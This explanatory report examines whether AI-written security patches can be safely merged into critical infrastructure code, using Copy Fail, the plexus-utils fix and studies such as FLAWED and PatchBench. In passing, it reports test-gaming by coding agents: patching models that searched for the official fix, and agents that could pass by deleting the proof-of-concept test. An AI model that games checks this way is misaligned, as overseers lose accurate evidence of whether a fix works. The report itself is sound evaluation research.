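# Can AI-Generated Security Patches Be Safely Merged into Critical Infrastructure Code?

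## What a security patch is and how it gets merged

A security patch is a change to a program's source code meant to remove a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker can exploit. For decades people wrote these patches by hand. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now write them too. They often do so as coding agents, which can read a codebase, run tools and edit files over many steps. Google's agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Google's figures in Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

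An AI-generated patch is one whose code a language model wrote, whether or not a person later edited or approved it. Like any other patch, it has no effect until the project's maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes, merge it into the official code. Maintainers usually receive patches as pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review, though the Linux kernel still takes its patches by email. Whether maintainers can safely merge AI-generated patches matters most when power grids, banks and hospitals run on the code.

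### What counts as critical infrastructure code

Some of this code is control software, which opens valves, trips breakers and shows operators the state of a plant or a grid. Control software depends on code that neither the plant's staff nor its equipment supplier wrote. Operating-system kernels manage memory and hardware, cryptographic libraries encrypt and authenticate traffic, and parsers turn incoming files and messages into data that a program can use. Much of this underlying code is open source, so anyone may read it and build it into a product, and very different products run the same code.

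*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces a Linux kernel flaw of the same name (CVE-2026-31431) to three merged changes. In 2011, kernel developers added an encryption routine that used its caller's output memory as scratch space, which did no harm at the time. In 2015, they opened the kernel's encryption functions to ordinary programs in a way that let a program pass in the kernel's cached copy of a file. In 2017, an optimisation made input and output share the same memory. After that, the scratch write could change the cached copy of a file that the user had no right to alter, and any local user could take full control of the machine. Each change was reasonable in isolation, as Im remarks, and the people who decide what enters the kernel accepted all three.

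The 2017 change entered the kernel in version 4.14, according to *CVE-2026-31431* (James, 2026). Im's team confirmed the flaw on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE, and says it affects essentially every Linux distribution shipped since 2017. It also affects industrial equipment. ABB, which makes electrical and automation equipment, found it in its Edgenius gateways and server. *"Copy Fail" Vulnerability in Multiple Industrial Products* (Siemens, 2026) lists it in several of Siemens' own product lines.

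Errors also spread when developers copy code from one project into another, and a correction in the original project does not automatically reach the copies. *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches* (Woo, Choi and Lee, 2025) found 302 pieces of incompletely patched code in the latest versions of 95 popular open-source projects.

### From report to repaired system

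Copy Fail also illustrates a repair from start to finish. Researchers at the security firm Theori, who had used an AI tool to scan the kernel's encryption code, reported the flaw privately to the kernel security team on 23 March 2026. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page requires a report to give the affected version, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it occurs and a reproducer. The security team sorts incoming reports and passes them to the maintainers of the affected code. Many reports include a proposed fix, so the team and the maintainers may have a candidate patch from the first day.

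Next, developers reproduce the problem with an input or script that triggers the vulnerability, called a reproducer or proof of concept. Under the kernel's rules, developers need a reproducer before they can consider a fix effective. It is the first test any patch has to pass, and developers discard the patch if the reproducer still triggers the vulnerability.

The person who writes a patch is the first who can stop a bad one, and can do so with the least effort. Under the kernel's rules, reporters who use AI tools should have the tool propose a fix and should test that fix before they send anything. Automated tests then reject some bad patches without human judgement, but only those that break behaviour covered by an existing test.

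Developers then review the patch. For Copy Fail, they proposed and reviewed patches on 25 March, two days after the report. A maintainer can refuse a patch, ask for a different approach, or rewrite it. Secrecy weakens the review. The kernel documentation warns that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix, since it may overlook a valid use of the code and has limited means to test. Reporters must now treat bugs found with AI assistance as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one at once, often on the same day. This lets more people examine the fix, including attackers.

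The merge followed on 1 April. Merging is the last point at which one decision can stop a bad patch from reaching everyone downstream. Writing on behalf of the kernel security team in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Greg KH (2026) said, "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over." Linus's tree is the main copy of the kernel, kept by Linus Torvalds. One participant replied in the same discussion that this is the current process but perhaps not the best one available.

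After a patch is merged, other people decide whether and when to release it. Kernel developers carry the fix back into older supported versions, and James lists 6.18.22 as one of the releases that contain it. Distributions such as Ubuntu or Red Hat build their own kernels and choose when to ship them, as do equipment makers for their devices. Any of them can hold a patch back, but each has less context than the maintainer who merged it. They also have limited time, because a merged patch in an open project is public and an attacker can use it to work out what the flaw was. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) found that more than half of the vulnerabilities it covered were fixed in public code over a week before anyone announced them. The Copy Fail fix was public for four weeks before the flaw was announced on 29 April, together with a working exploit.

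The operator of the plant, bank or hospital is the last person who can refuse a patch. The operator tests the update and decides when to install it under its own rules. That decision can come late. Siemens published its advisory on 8 September, 160 days after the merge, and was still preparing fixed versions for some products. An application built from many open-source parts takes even longer to update, because each part needs its own patch and new release, in sequence, according to Help Net Security.

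### When a patch is correct

*SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, sets three conditions for an effective security fix. The fix must remove the given vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve what the program did before. A patch is correct if it meets all three. To meet the first, it has to close every path to the vulnerability, including paths that nobody has reported.

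The evidence a maintainer has covers these conditions unevenly. A proof of concept shows one path to the flaw, and existing tests show that some of the old behaviour survives. No ready-made test exists for vulnerabilities the patch introduces, because nobody could have written an input to trigger them before the patch existed. Li and colleagues point out that automated repair of ordinary bugs usually starts from a full test suite, whereas vulnerability repair typically starts from a single proof of concept.

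A plausible patch is one that blocks the proof of concept and passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second survey of the field, similarly defines it as a patch that has passed a security check that may not have been thorough enough to show that the vulnerability is gone.

Woo and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which Electron, a widely used toolkit for desktop applications, had a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a user's machine through a specially built web address. Its developers responded with a list of forbidden patterns, but the list was case-sensitive, so an attacker could get past it by changing the capitalization. The original attack would have failed against the patched version, so anyone who tested only that attack would have called the flaw fixed. The Electron team had to issue a second patch, and the hole in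 the first one received its own CVE number.

Much of the difficulty is finding the right place to make the change. Hu and colleagues distinguish the lines where a vulnerability resides from the lines a developer must modify to fix it, which may be different. In Copy Fail, the stray write happened in the encryption routine from 2011. The root cause, the defect that made the vulnerability possible, was the shared memory introduced in 2017 in a different file. The kernel developers fixed it there by undoing the optimisation, so that input and output occupied separate memory again. A patch that shielded only the file attacked in the published demonstration would have stopped the demonstration but left every other readable file exposed.

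### Who decides: three levels of automation

"AI-generated" covers quite different working arrangements, and they differ in who is left to notice that a patch is only plausible.

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI drafts a patch and a person rewrites it. To do this, the person has to understand the flaw and treat the AI's draft as one suggestion among others. A wrong draft wastes time, but the person rewriting it can catch the error before the patch reaches a reviewer.

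More is at stake when an AI writes the patch and a person approves it, because the model's own code enters the project and the person only judges it. Open-source projects mostly work this way now, or use the more cautious version. Help Net Security reports that the maintainers who decide what enters an official release still have to judge AI output themselves. The Linux kernel's rules welcome AI-written fixes but leave the decision to maintainers, and they state that many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it.

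Finally, the AI may both write the patch and merge it. No person looks at the individual patch before it becomes official, so only automated checks can stop a wrong patch from reaching every system downstream. Safety then depends entirely on what those checks can detect, rather than on how well people recognise bad patches. A maintainer who approves patches without reading them has in effect also let the AI merge them.

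### How often human-written patches fail

People write bad security patches too, so any verdict on AI needs their failure rate for comparison. The commonly cited figure is 12%, which the survey by Li and colleagues gives as the share of security patches that are defective. It says 7% fail to fix the target vulnerability fully and 5% introduce new ones. The survey takes these numbers from a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, where they mean something slightly different.

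Li and Paxson collected 4,080 security fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, starting from links in the US National Vulnerability Database. They then searched each project's history for later changes whose description mentioned the same vulnerability or the same fix. They found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one change (coincidentally the same as the number of projects). For 242 of these, all the changes had landed within 24 hours, so they treated them as one fix delivered in pieces. That left 440, or 14.2% of the 3,094 vulnerabilities. They read a random sample of 50 by hand. The first patch was incomplete in 26 cases and "regressive", meaning it introduced a new error, in 17. Four of these cases had both problems. From this sample, they estimated that the first patch was incomplete for about 7% of all the vulnerabilities and regressive for about 5%.

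Adding the 7% and 5% therefore counts some patches twice. When each patch is counted once, 39 of the 50 had a defect of either kind, or about 11% of all the vulnerabilities. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from roughly 9% to 12%. For the 5%, Li and Paxson counted any new error that required a later correction, whether or not an attacker could use it. The rate at which human patches open new security holes must be lower, but their study does not report it.

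In another respect, the estimate is probably too low, because the search could find a bad patch only if someone had later repaired it and mentioned the connection to the original patch. Patches from the last years before the study had also had little time for problems to appear. Repairs were slow, with a median gap between fixes of about six months where the first patch was incomplete and about one month where it had caused a new error.

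Newer studies found somewhat lower rates. Woo and colleagues searched for supplementary patches with a program instead of by hand, and found them for 476 of 8,100 security patches, or 5.9%. They confirmed that 239 of these needed the supplement because the first patch could cause further security problems. For 84.6% of the 476, the public vulnerability databases did not indicate that a second patch was necessary, so a company that installed the published fix had no reason to look for another. *Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of incorrect Linux kernel patches at about 6%, but it covers kernel bug fixes in general, many of them for faults found by automated testing. A human defect rate between 6% and 12% fits all three studies, and the true rate is more likely to be above what the methods could detect than below it.

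All of these patches had passed whatever review their projects applied. The count of defective patches leaves out human drafts that maintainers rejected and merged patches whose defects nobody has noticed yet. AI-generated patches in a laboratory test have not been reviewed, and researchers look for their defects immediately. Comparing their failure rate with the 12% therefore makes the AI look worse than a like-for-like comparison would.

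## How an AI-written fix can fail or add a new flaw

The faulty Electron patch stopped the reported attack but left the flaw open. AI-generated patches fail in the same way, and how coding agents usually work does little to prevent this.

### One test for writing the patch and for checking it

A coding agent typically starts with the source code, a proof of concept and a crash report. The crash report usually comes from a sanitizer, a tool that developers build into a test version of the program to halt it at a memory error and list the functions that were running. The agent picks a likely place for the fault, edits the code, rebuilds it and runs the proof of concept again. If the attack still works, the agent gets the error output and tries another edit. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) built one such agent, Kumushi, described in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*. It stops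 as soon as a patch compiles, blocks the proof of concept and passes the project's existing tests.

The agent therefore uses the proof of concept twice, once to work out what to fix and again to decide whether the fix worked. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) call this the oracle-reuse problem in *P2PATCH* (in testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides if a program behaved correctly). A correct patch blocks every input that triggers the flaw, but the agent checks only the one in the bug report. Many edits block that input without repairing the flaw. The program could skip the line that crashed, for instance, or refuse files with one unusual property that the input happens to have. Because the agent stops at the first edit that passes the check, it can accept one of these instead of a real repair, which researchers call overfitting.

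Iranmanesh and colleagues twice had Claude Haiku 4.5 repair the same flaw in hutool, a Java utility library. The first time, the model had only a description produced with a code-analysis tool, and its patch blocked four of the five attacks that the researchers had withheld. The second time, the model also had a working exploit. It repaired the path that exploit used, and its patch blocked only one of the five attacks.

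Across all 101 vulnerabilities in the experiment, agents that were given an exploit wrote patches that blocked slightly more of the held-back attacks, though the difference was small enough to be chance. That one case therefore doesn't mean agents should work without exploits. The problem is relying on the same exploit to approve the patch. When the researchers had an agent attack patches that had passed this check, it found another working exploit in 41% of runs.

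Even rerunning the proof-of-concept attack against the patched program can give a false pass. If the program no longer builds or the test times out, the attack fails too, and a system that doesn't check for these failures counts the patch as a success. An agent that can edit the test files could also cause a false pass by deleting the proof of concept. Iranmanesh and colleagues built their system to rule out both problems.

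### Two fixes for one flaw in plexus-utils

The build system Maven, which many Java projects use, depends heavily on plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives, among other things. File names in an archive may include a path. The original code joined each name to the path of the extraction folder and wrote the file to the resulting path. A file named `../escape.txt` therefore landed one level above the extraction folder, so an attacker could place files outside that folder.

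In 2016 the developers added a check. In simplified form, it read:

```java
if (!filePath.startsWith(dirPath)) {
    reject();
}
```

`startsWith` compares characters and has no notion of folders. If the extraction folder is `/tmp/x/target`, then `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` starts with exactly the same characters, although it lies in a different folder. The check lets it through. In 2025 the developers replaced the condition:

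```java
if (!canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
        && !canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath)) {
    reject();
}
```

The new code resolves both paths to their real locations, then adds a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing them. `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` does not start with `/tmp/x/target/`, so the program rejects it.

| Name in the archive | Where the file would land | 2016 check | 2025 check |
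|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | accepts | accepts |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | rejects | rejects |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | accepts | rejects |

Both fixes came from the project itself, so the mistake was not an AI's, but the example shows how an incomplete fix can pass its test, whoever wrote it. A developer who reran the reported attack in 2016 would have seen the program reject it, along with any longer chain of `../` that ended above the folder. When Iranmanesh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the original flaw, its single-pass patch also blocked the `target_EVIL` path. They could not rule out that the flaw or its later correction was in the model's training data.

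The remaining gap received its own CVE number nine and a half years after the first fix. *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. That seems high, since an attacker can only reach paths that begin with the same characters as the extraction folder's path. Other projects made the same mistake in their official fixes. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 gaps in official fixes that the projects themselves later closed, typically about two years after the original patch.

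### Stopping the symptom

Many of the clearest examples of AI failures come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran two coding agents on the 63 vulnerabilities from the final, most of which the organisers had planted in real open-source projects. Security experts read the patches that had passed every automated check and classified the mistakes they found. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the examples are better evidence of what kinds of mistake occur than of how often current models make them.

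One common mistake was to repair the wrong root cause. Several of the planted flaws sent PDFBox, a library that reads PDF files, into an endless loop. The agents often added a fixed limit on the number of rounds. A made-up loop shows the difference:

```java
while (position < end) {
    position += recordLength;   // never ends if recordLength is 0
}

// symptom: give up after 10,000 rounds
while (position < end && rounds++ < 10000) { ... }

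// root cause: refuse a record that has no length
if (recordLength <= 0) throw new IOException("bad record length");
```

The limit stops the program from hanging on the malicious file. But the program still accepts the impossible record, and it now silently truncates any legitimate file with more than 10,000 records. None of the seven finalist systems patched the PDFBox loops either. A hang leaves much less evidence than a crash, because there is no crash report pointing to the failing line.

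Agents also fix only the symptom when they do have a crash report. The audio file library libsndfile reads some compressed recordings in blocks, and the file's header gives the length of each block. The decoder relies on the data after each block's own header being a multiple of 4 bytes per channel. In a stereo file, the block header takes up 8 bytes and the remaining data must be a multiple of 8 bytes long. A malicious file can set the block length to 20 bytes, which leaves 12 bytes of data, and the decoder then writes past the end of its memory.

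Wang and colleagues compared two patches for this flaw, both written with GPT-5.2. Kumushi's patch performs the division when the program reads the header and rejects the file if there is a remainder. OpenAI's coding agent Codex instead put a guard around each write in the decoding loop. Codex had worked out the correct check earlier in the run but dropped it after reading more of the surrounding code. Both patches stopped the original attack and passed the project's tests and twelve hours of fuzzing.

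The guard in the Codex patch protects the loop, but the rest of the library still treats a file with an impossible block length as valid. Wang and colleagues relied on graduate students with security experience to distinguish root-cause repairs from symptom fixes. The students' labels are judgements about risk, which are weaker evidence than a working exploit. No single tool always produces the better patch. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler produced faulty instructions that caused a crash much later, when another part of the program ran them. Kumushi guarded the crash site, while Codex wrote its own tool to decode the instructions and traced the fault to the compiler. Human developers also patch symptoms, even in code they know well, so Wang and colleagues did not treat the official patches as the right answer.

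### Closing one path of several

Sometimes the agent understands the flaw but repairs it in too few places. The networking library Mongoose combines its source files into one large file. Markers in that file caused crash reports to list the original files instead, so the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment patched those and missed the combined one.

One flaw in PDFBox allowed a malicious document to make the program fetch other files or addresses through an XML feature called external entities. Preventing this requires switching off several settings in the XML parser. The agents' patches changed some of these settings but missed a critical one. Every line in the patches is correct, so a reviewer who knows only roughly what such a fix looks like could easily approve them.

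Two further cases involved dangling pointers, which are references to memory the program has already released. The fault was in a shared memory function, but the agents patched the code that called it. Their change protects only that caller, so other code that uses the function in the same way can still run into the fault.

### Keeping the dangerous part

A patch can also block every known attack and still be fragile. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities that needed complex fixes, including Copy Fail. The researchers chose recently disclosed vulnerabilities, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. One was in Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications. The framework passed user text to an evaluator, a component that interprets text as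 small expressions and runs them. This evaluator was powerful enough to let an attacker run commands on the server.

Both models often escaped certain characters in the user's text, which means marking them so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. They left the evaluator itself alone. The right fix replaces it with a restricted one that cannot run dangerous expressions:

```java
fullEvaluator.run(expression(input));           // vulnerable
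fullEvaluator.run(expression(escape(input)));   // fragile
restrictedEvaluator.run(expression(input));     // sound
```

(The names are simplified.) The fragile version is safe only if the list of escaped characters is complete and nobody later writes code that passes input to the evaluator without escaping it. An unexpected character does much less harm with the restricted evaluator.

More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as resolving the vulnerability had a weakness of this kind. The researchers had already judged that these patches closed the known attack paths, so they are not failures in the same sense as the 2016 plexus-utils fix. A maintainer in a hurry might reasonably merge one as a temporary measure. The danger is that the project then marks the flaw as fixed and nobody returns to the evaluator.

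### Changing what the program does

Existing tests can miss a flaw that a patch adds, because they check only some of the code's behaviour. In libavif, an image library, one AI-written patch removed a crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures, which no test checked. The library calculates some colours from neighbouring pixels, and the patch handled those neighbours incorrectly.

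The commons-compress library, which unpacks archives, had a flaw involving symbolic links, small files that point to other files. The patch rewrote relative links, which give a path from the link's own folder, as absolute links, which give the full path. It should have checked that each link stayed inside the extraction folder. With the patch, files unpack normally and the attack fails, but if the user later moves the folder, the links still point to the old location.

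1Password's researchers saw the models write patches that rejected valid input along with malicious input, or that subtly changed how a program parses expressions. Some patches replaced an allowlist, which admits only what is known to be safe, with a denylist, which blocks only what is known to be dangerous. This change weakens security as well as altering behaviour, because a denylist admits any attack its author did not foresee. Electron's developers had the same problem with their list of forbidden patterns.

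A patch that makes software reject some valid input is a nuisance on a website. In a control system, that input may be a sensor message or a valve command, and rejecting it can cause the outage the patch was meant to prevent.

### Adding a new bug

The patches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also introduced faults that had not been there before. In shadowsocks-libev, a program that routes internet traffic through another server, an agent added a `break`, an instruction to leave the current block of code. In outline, with invented names, the result looked like this:

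```c
case SPECIAL_CHARACTER:
    check_space(buffer);
    break;                    // the patch added this line
    write_encoded(buffer);    // the program never gets here
```

The memory error was gone, but so was part of the program's character encoding.

In systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, the original flaw was a dangling pointer, which let the program use memory after releasing it. One patch prevented this by removing the call that released the memory, but the program then leaked a little memory each time the code ran. The leak may never matter on a desktop computer that restarts every day, but a server that runs for months could run out of memory, and an attacker who can trigger the code at will could speed this up. The original crash also appeared only on the second run of the proof of concept, so a tester who ran it just once would have seen no fault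 even in a bad patch.

Neither example gives an attacker control of the machine. AI-written patches do sometimes add new security holes, though less often than they fail to close the old one. In the 1Password study, 2.3% of the patches fixed the original flaw but introduced a new security problem, and another 2.2% introduced one without fixing the original, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

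### Facts the code does not contain

Some patches fail because the right fix depends on knowledge from outside the code. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, AI-written patches confused two lengths that Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has to handle for each packet. One is the length stated in the packet, which the sender writes and can falsify, and the other is the number of bytes that actually arrived. If a packet is labeled as 1,000 bytes but contains 60, a patch that checks against the stated length looks sensible but still lets the program read 940 bytes too far.

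Another Wireshark flaw involved GVCP, a protocol for controlling industrial cameras. GVCP reserves fixed addresses so that devices can find each other on a network, and a correct patch had to fit how Wireshark tracks them. An engineer who works with these cameras would know to check this. Industrial equipment relies on many such conventions, often described in documents that a coding agent does not have, so the problem could be worse for control software than for the widely used libraries in the competition.

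### What a poor bug description does

An agent starts its search from the bug report. If the report names the wrong cause, the agent may edit code that has little to do with the flaw, and the patch can still block the one attack it is tested on. 1Password's researchers measured the effect by giving models descriptions of varying accuracy. With carefully checked, correct guidance, 31% of patches fixed the flaw without side effects. When the description was wrong about the root cause or the fix, 15% did.

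An AI-written fix may also add a flaw because the report it is based on lacks detail. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) examines patches that Llama 3.3 and three coding agents wrote for ordinary bug reports and feature requests. The new vulnerabilities tended to come from reports without code examples, expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the problem. This is a correlation, and vague reports may describe harder problems. But missing detail is a plausible cause, because a model without a description of the intended behaviour has to guess it, and a patch based on a wrong guess can pass the tests.

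Deliberately misleading bug reports can also produce insecure patches that pass tests.

More information about a bug doesn't always help an agent fix it. Wang and colleagues examined 24 bugs that an older agent, PatchAgent, had failed to fix in ten attempts. In nine of them, the agent never looked at the right place. In another nine, it looked at the right line but then read unrelated code and made its edit somewhere else. In the last six, it kept to the right line but could not write a patch that compiled and stopped the crash. A better bug report might have helped with the first nine, but in the other fifteen the agent had already found the place to repair.

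## Controlled tests of AI-written security patches

Researchers measure how often AI-written security patches fail by having AI models repair many known flaws and then checking every patch. Reported failure rates range from under 1% to over 70%, largely because the studies count different things.

### Six hard vulnerabilities

The password manager company 1Password published its patching study, FLAWED, on 6 August 2026 and updated it on 26 October. The name stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects", meaning patches that look like repairs but are faulty. In the tests, described in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair Copy Fail, the Spring AI flaw, and vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line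 AI assistant. The official fix for each vulnerability changed several files, functions or code paths.

All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Studies often use flaws disclosed six to eighteen months earlier, Hoodlet told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. A model that has memorized the official fix will look better at repair than it is.

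Some evidence supports this concern. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written patches for 300 older vulnerabilities with the developers' own. On average, 25% of the patches from three coding agents were nearly the same as the official ones. The share was 11% when the same kinds of model saw only the vulnerable code and could not run anything. Shen and colleagues suspect that the agents' wider view of the code helps the model recall the old patch. However, an agent that can search the whole project may also find the right fix more often, and some fixes, such as adding a missing length check, can be written in only a few ways.

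In the FLAWED study, each model worked in three modes. It wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. Nine prompts for each vulnerability varied the style of the request, the instructions, and how complete and correct the information was. The researchers ran every combination twenty times, which gave 540 patches per vulnerability from each model and 6,480 in total. They then had an AI model read the record of each attempt. It flagged 400 in which the patching model had gone looking for the official fix, and the researchers left these out. The other 6,080 patches fell into five groups:

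| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.4% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

Published success rates for the study differ because they combine these groups differently. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* (2026) gives 47%, close to the 46.1% of patches that fixed the flaw without adding another, whether or not they changed other behaviour. *Off-by-1 Labs*, the web page of 1Password's research unit, reports that 17% of the patches fixed the flaw robustly. This is about what remains of the 26% after removing the roughly one-third that were fragile, like the patches that left Spring AI's dangerous evaluator in place.

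The effect of correct guidance is harder to determine because 1Password has changed the share of patches it reports as clean with such guidance, from 65% in August to 31% now. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the 65% figure from the original paper, along with 15.2% for wrong guidance. 1Password's updated summary gives no reason for the change, and Hoodlet is not an author of the update.

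The overall 26.0% and the result for wrong guidance have not changed, so a general regrading is an unlikely cause. A change in which prompts count as good guidance would fit better. If wrong guidance gave 15% and all attempts together gave 26%, at most about a fifth of the attempts can belong to a group with a 65% success rate. The August figure may therefore have covered only the most helpful prompts, while the October figure covers every prompt with correct information, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. Until 1Password explains the change, 31% is the figure to use. At that rate, more than two thirds of the patches had a defect even when the prompt gave a correct diagnosis.

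### How far to trust the FLAWED figures

The 6,080 patches are repeated attempts at six vulnerabilities, and success rates varied widely among them. The study therefore measures performance on these six quite precisely but is a much weaker guide to performance on other flaws. The researchers also deliberately chose hard cases. Results should be better for a flaw that needs only a single missing length check than for Copy Fail.

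The researchers limited the cost and left the models' effort settings at their defaults, which were medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8. After publication, critics told 1Password that these constraints might have held the models back. A higher spending limit alone would probably not have helped much. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit per vulnerability up to fivefold in their own tests, they solved hardly any more. They did not test higher effort settings in this way, so the criticism of the effort settings still stands.

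Each attempt, including validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so twenty attempts to patch one vulnerability cost about $50. Someone then has to work out which patch is good, and 1Password did not measure the cost of that work.

The grading is the study's weakest point, because AI models did it. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and the researchers averaged the two results. Averaging corrects for a model grading its own patches too leniently, but not for mistakes that both models miss. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' review in 65.9% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be minor, such as a disagreement over whether a working fix had side effects, because there were five possible outcomes.

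Two of the known grading errors are substantial. The kernel developers' official fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a count or limit that is wrong by one), which they corrected in the next change. The graders received the official fix without that correction and treated it as the right answer. Of 783 AI-written patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders noticed it in 24. If each of the other 224 counts as a new vulnerability, the share of patches that introduced a vulnerability rises from 4.5% to about 8%. For the Chrome flaw, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach only moved the memory error to another function, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

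flyingpenguin presents these errors as proof that 1Password published figures it knew to be false. The charge of disinformation goes too far, because the researchers found the errors themselves and described them in the paper. But they kept the uncorrected numbers in the abstract, where most readers will look. Both errors also make the models look better than they were, so correcting them would lower the 26%. The remaining disagreements between graders and humans could push it in either direction.

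1Password gains publicity from an alarming result, especially because this was a new research unit's first project. It has also given conflicting accounts of what the team expected. The August paper predicts that models would fail or add vulnerabilities in more than 30% of attempts, while the updated web page says the team expected them to succeed in more than 67%. The results match the paper's prediction and contradict the one on the web page. However, 1Password released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it had excluded, along with the software that produced and graded them, so others can redo the grading.

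The study has no comparison group of experienced developers fixing the same six flaws from the same prompts, including the prompts with wrong information. flyingpenguin points out that the first official fix for Copy Fail was defective. People write faulty patches too, but one or two such cases are too few to estimate how often their fixes fail.

### The researchers' verdict and Anthropic's reply

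Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known ones. They still think AI can help fix security problems at scale in tightly constrained set-ups where skilled engineers who know the code supervise the work.

The figures only partly support the first half of this verdict. In the study, 74% of the patches had at least one of these defects. But a sensible automated system would test patches and discard those that fail, whereas the study's percentages include every attempt that wasn't flagged for looking up the answer. Whether such a system does more harm than good depends on how many bad patches pass its tests, which the overall percentages do not show.

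1Password asked the companies behind the models for comment. Anthropic's published reply does not dispute the results. It says that models can now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. Anthropic therefore recommends verifying patches by running the patched program rather than reading the code, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers at current model capabilities. Anthropic sells models that write patches, so it has an interest in presenting verification as the problem. Still, the Copy Fail grades support its point, since two models comparing patches with an official fix missed the same error about nine times in ten.

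1Password now considers stronger verification the next thing to test. Other researchers have already measured how many bad patches pass verification that consists of running tests.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

The first large set of results came from the AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and a minimal agent called MultiRetrieval, on vulnerabilities from the challenge. MultiRetrieval searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Each agent had three runs per vulnerability and up to three patches per run.

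Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, and MultiRetrieval produced 57. Security experts then reviewed these patches and rejected 20 of Claude Code's (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's (46%). This reversed the agents' ranking, leaving Claude Code with 33 vulnerabilities solved and MultiRetrieval with 31. The model calls cost $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval, and the expert review took one person-week per agent.

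The competition's own results varied far more. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours in the final, and the share of their submitted patches that were valid ranged from 23.3% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish. Theori, the firm that later found Copy Fail, reached 31.7%. The winner, Team Atlanta, reached 83.8%, and second-place Trail of Bits reached 79.2%.

These percentages reflect the teams' tactics as much as their skill. A team with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost only 6% of its points there, so wrong answers carried little penalty. Fuzzing Brain and Theori submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates well enough. Shellphish filtered its patches strictly, for instance by fuzzing the patched program for five minutes, but Zhang and colleagues caution that its perfect score may also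 reflect which challenges it patched. The more accurate teams typically had failure rates of 16% to 21%.

The models behind those results are now old. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues tested newer ones on a harder task. They had noticed that agents tend to edit the functions that appear in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 81% of its patches for older vulnerabilities, and still did so in 64% of its patches where the developers had made their repair elsewhere. They therefore built their test, PatchBench, from 213 C and C++ vulnerabilities whose correct repair lies outside those functions.

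To keep the agents from relying on memory, the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old official patch no longer fit. They also disabled web access. They checked by hand whether each reference patch removed the root cause, and dropped the flaws whose official fixes did not.

They then used fuzzing to create two sets of inputs for every vulnerability. One set consisted of variations on the original attack, typically a few dozen. A patch had to block all of them. The other set consisted of harmless inputs, on which the patched program had to give the same output as the version with the reference patch, without any new memory errors. It also had to pass the project's own tests. Seven of the eleven agents did as follows:

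| Agent | Blocked original attack | Blocked all variations | Kept behaviour intact | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
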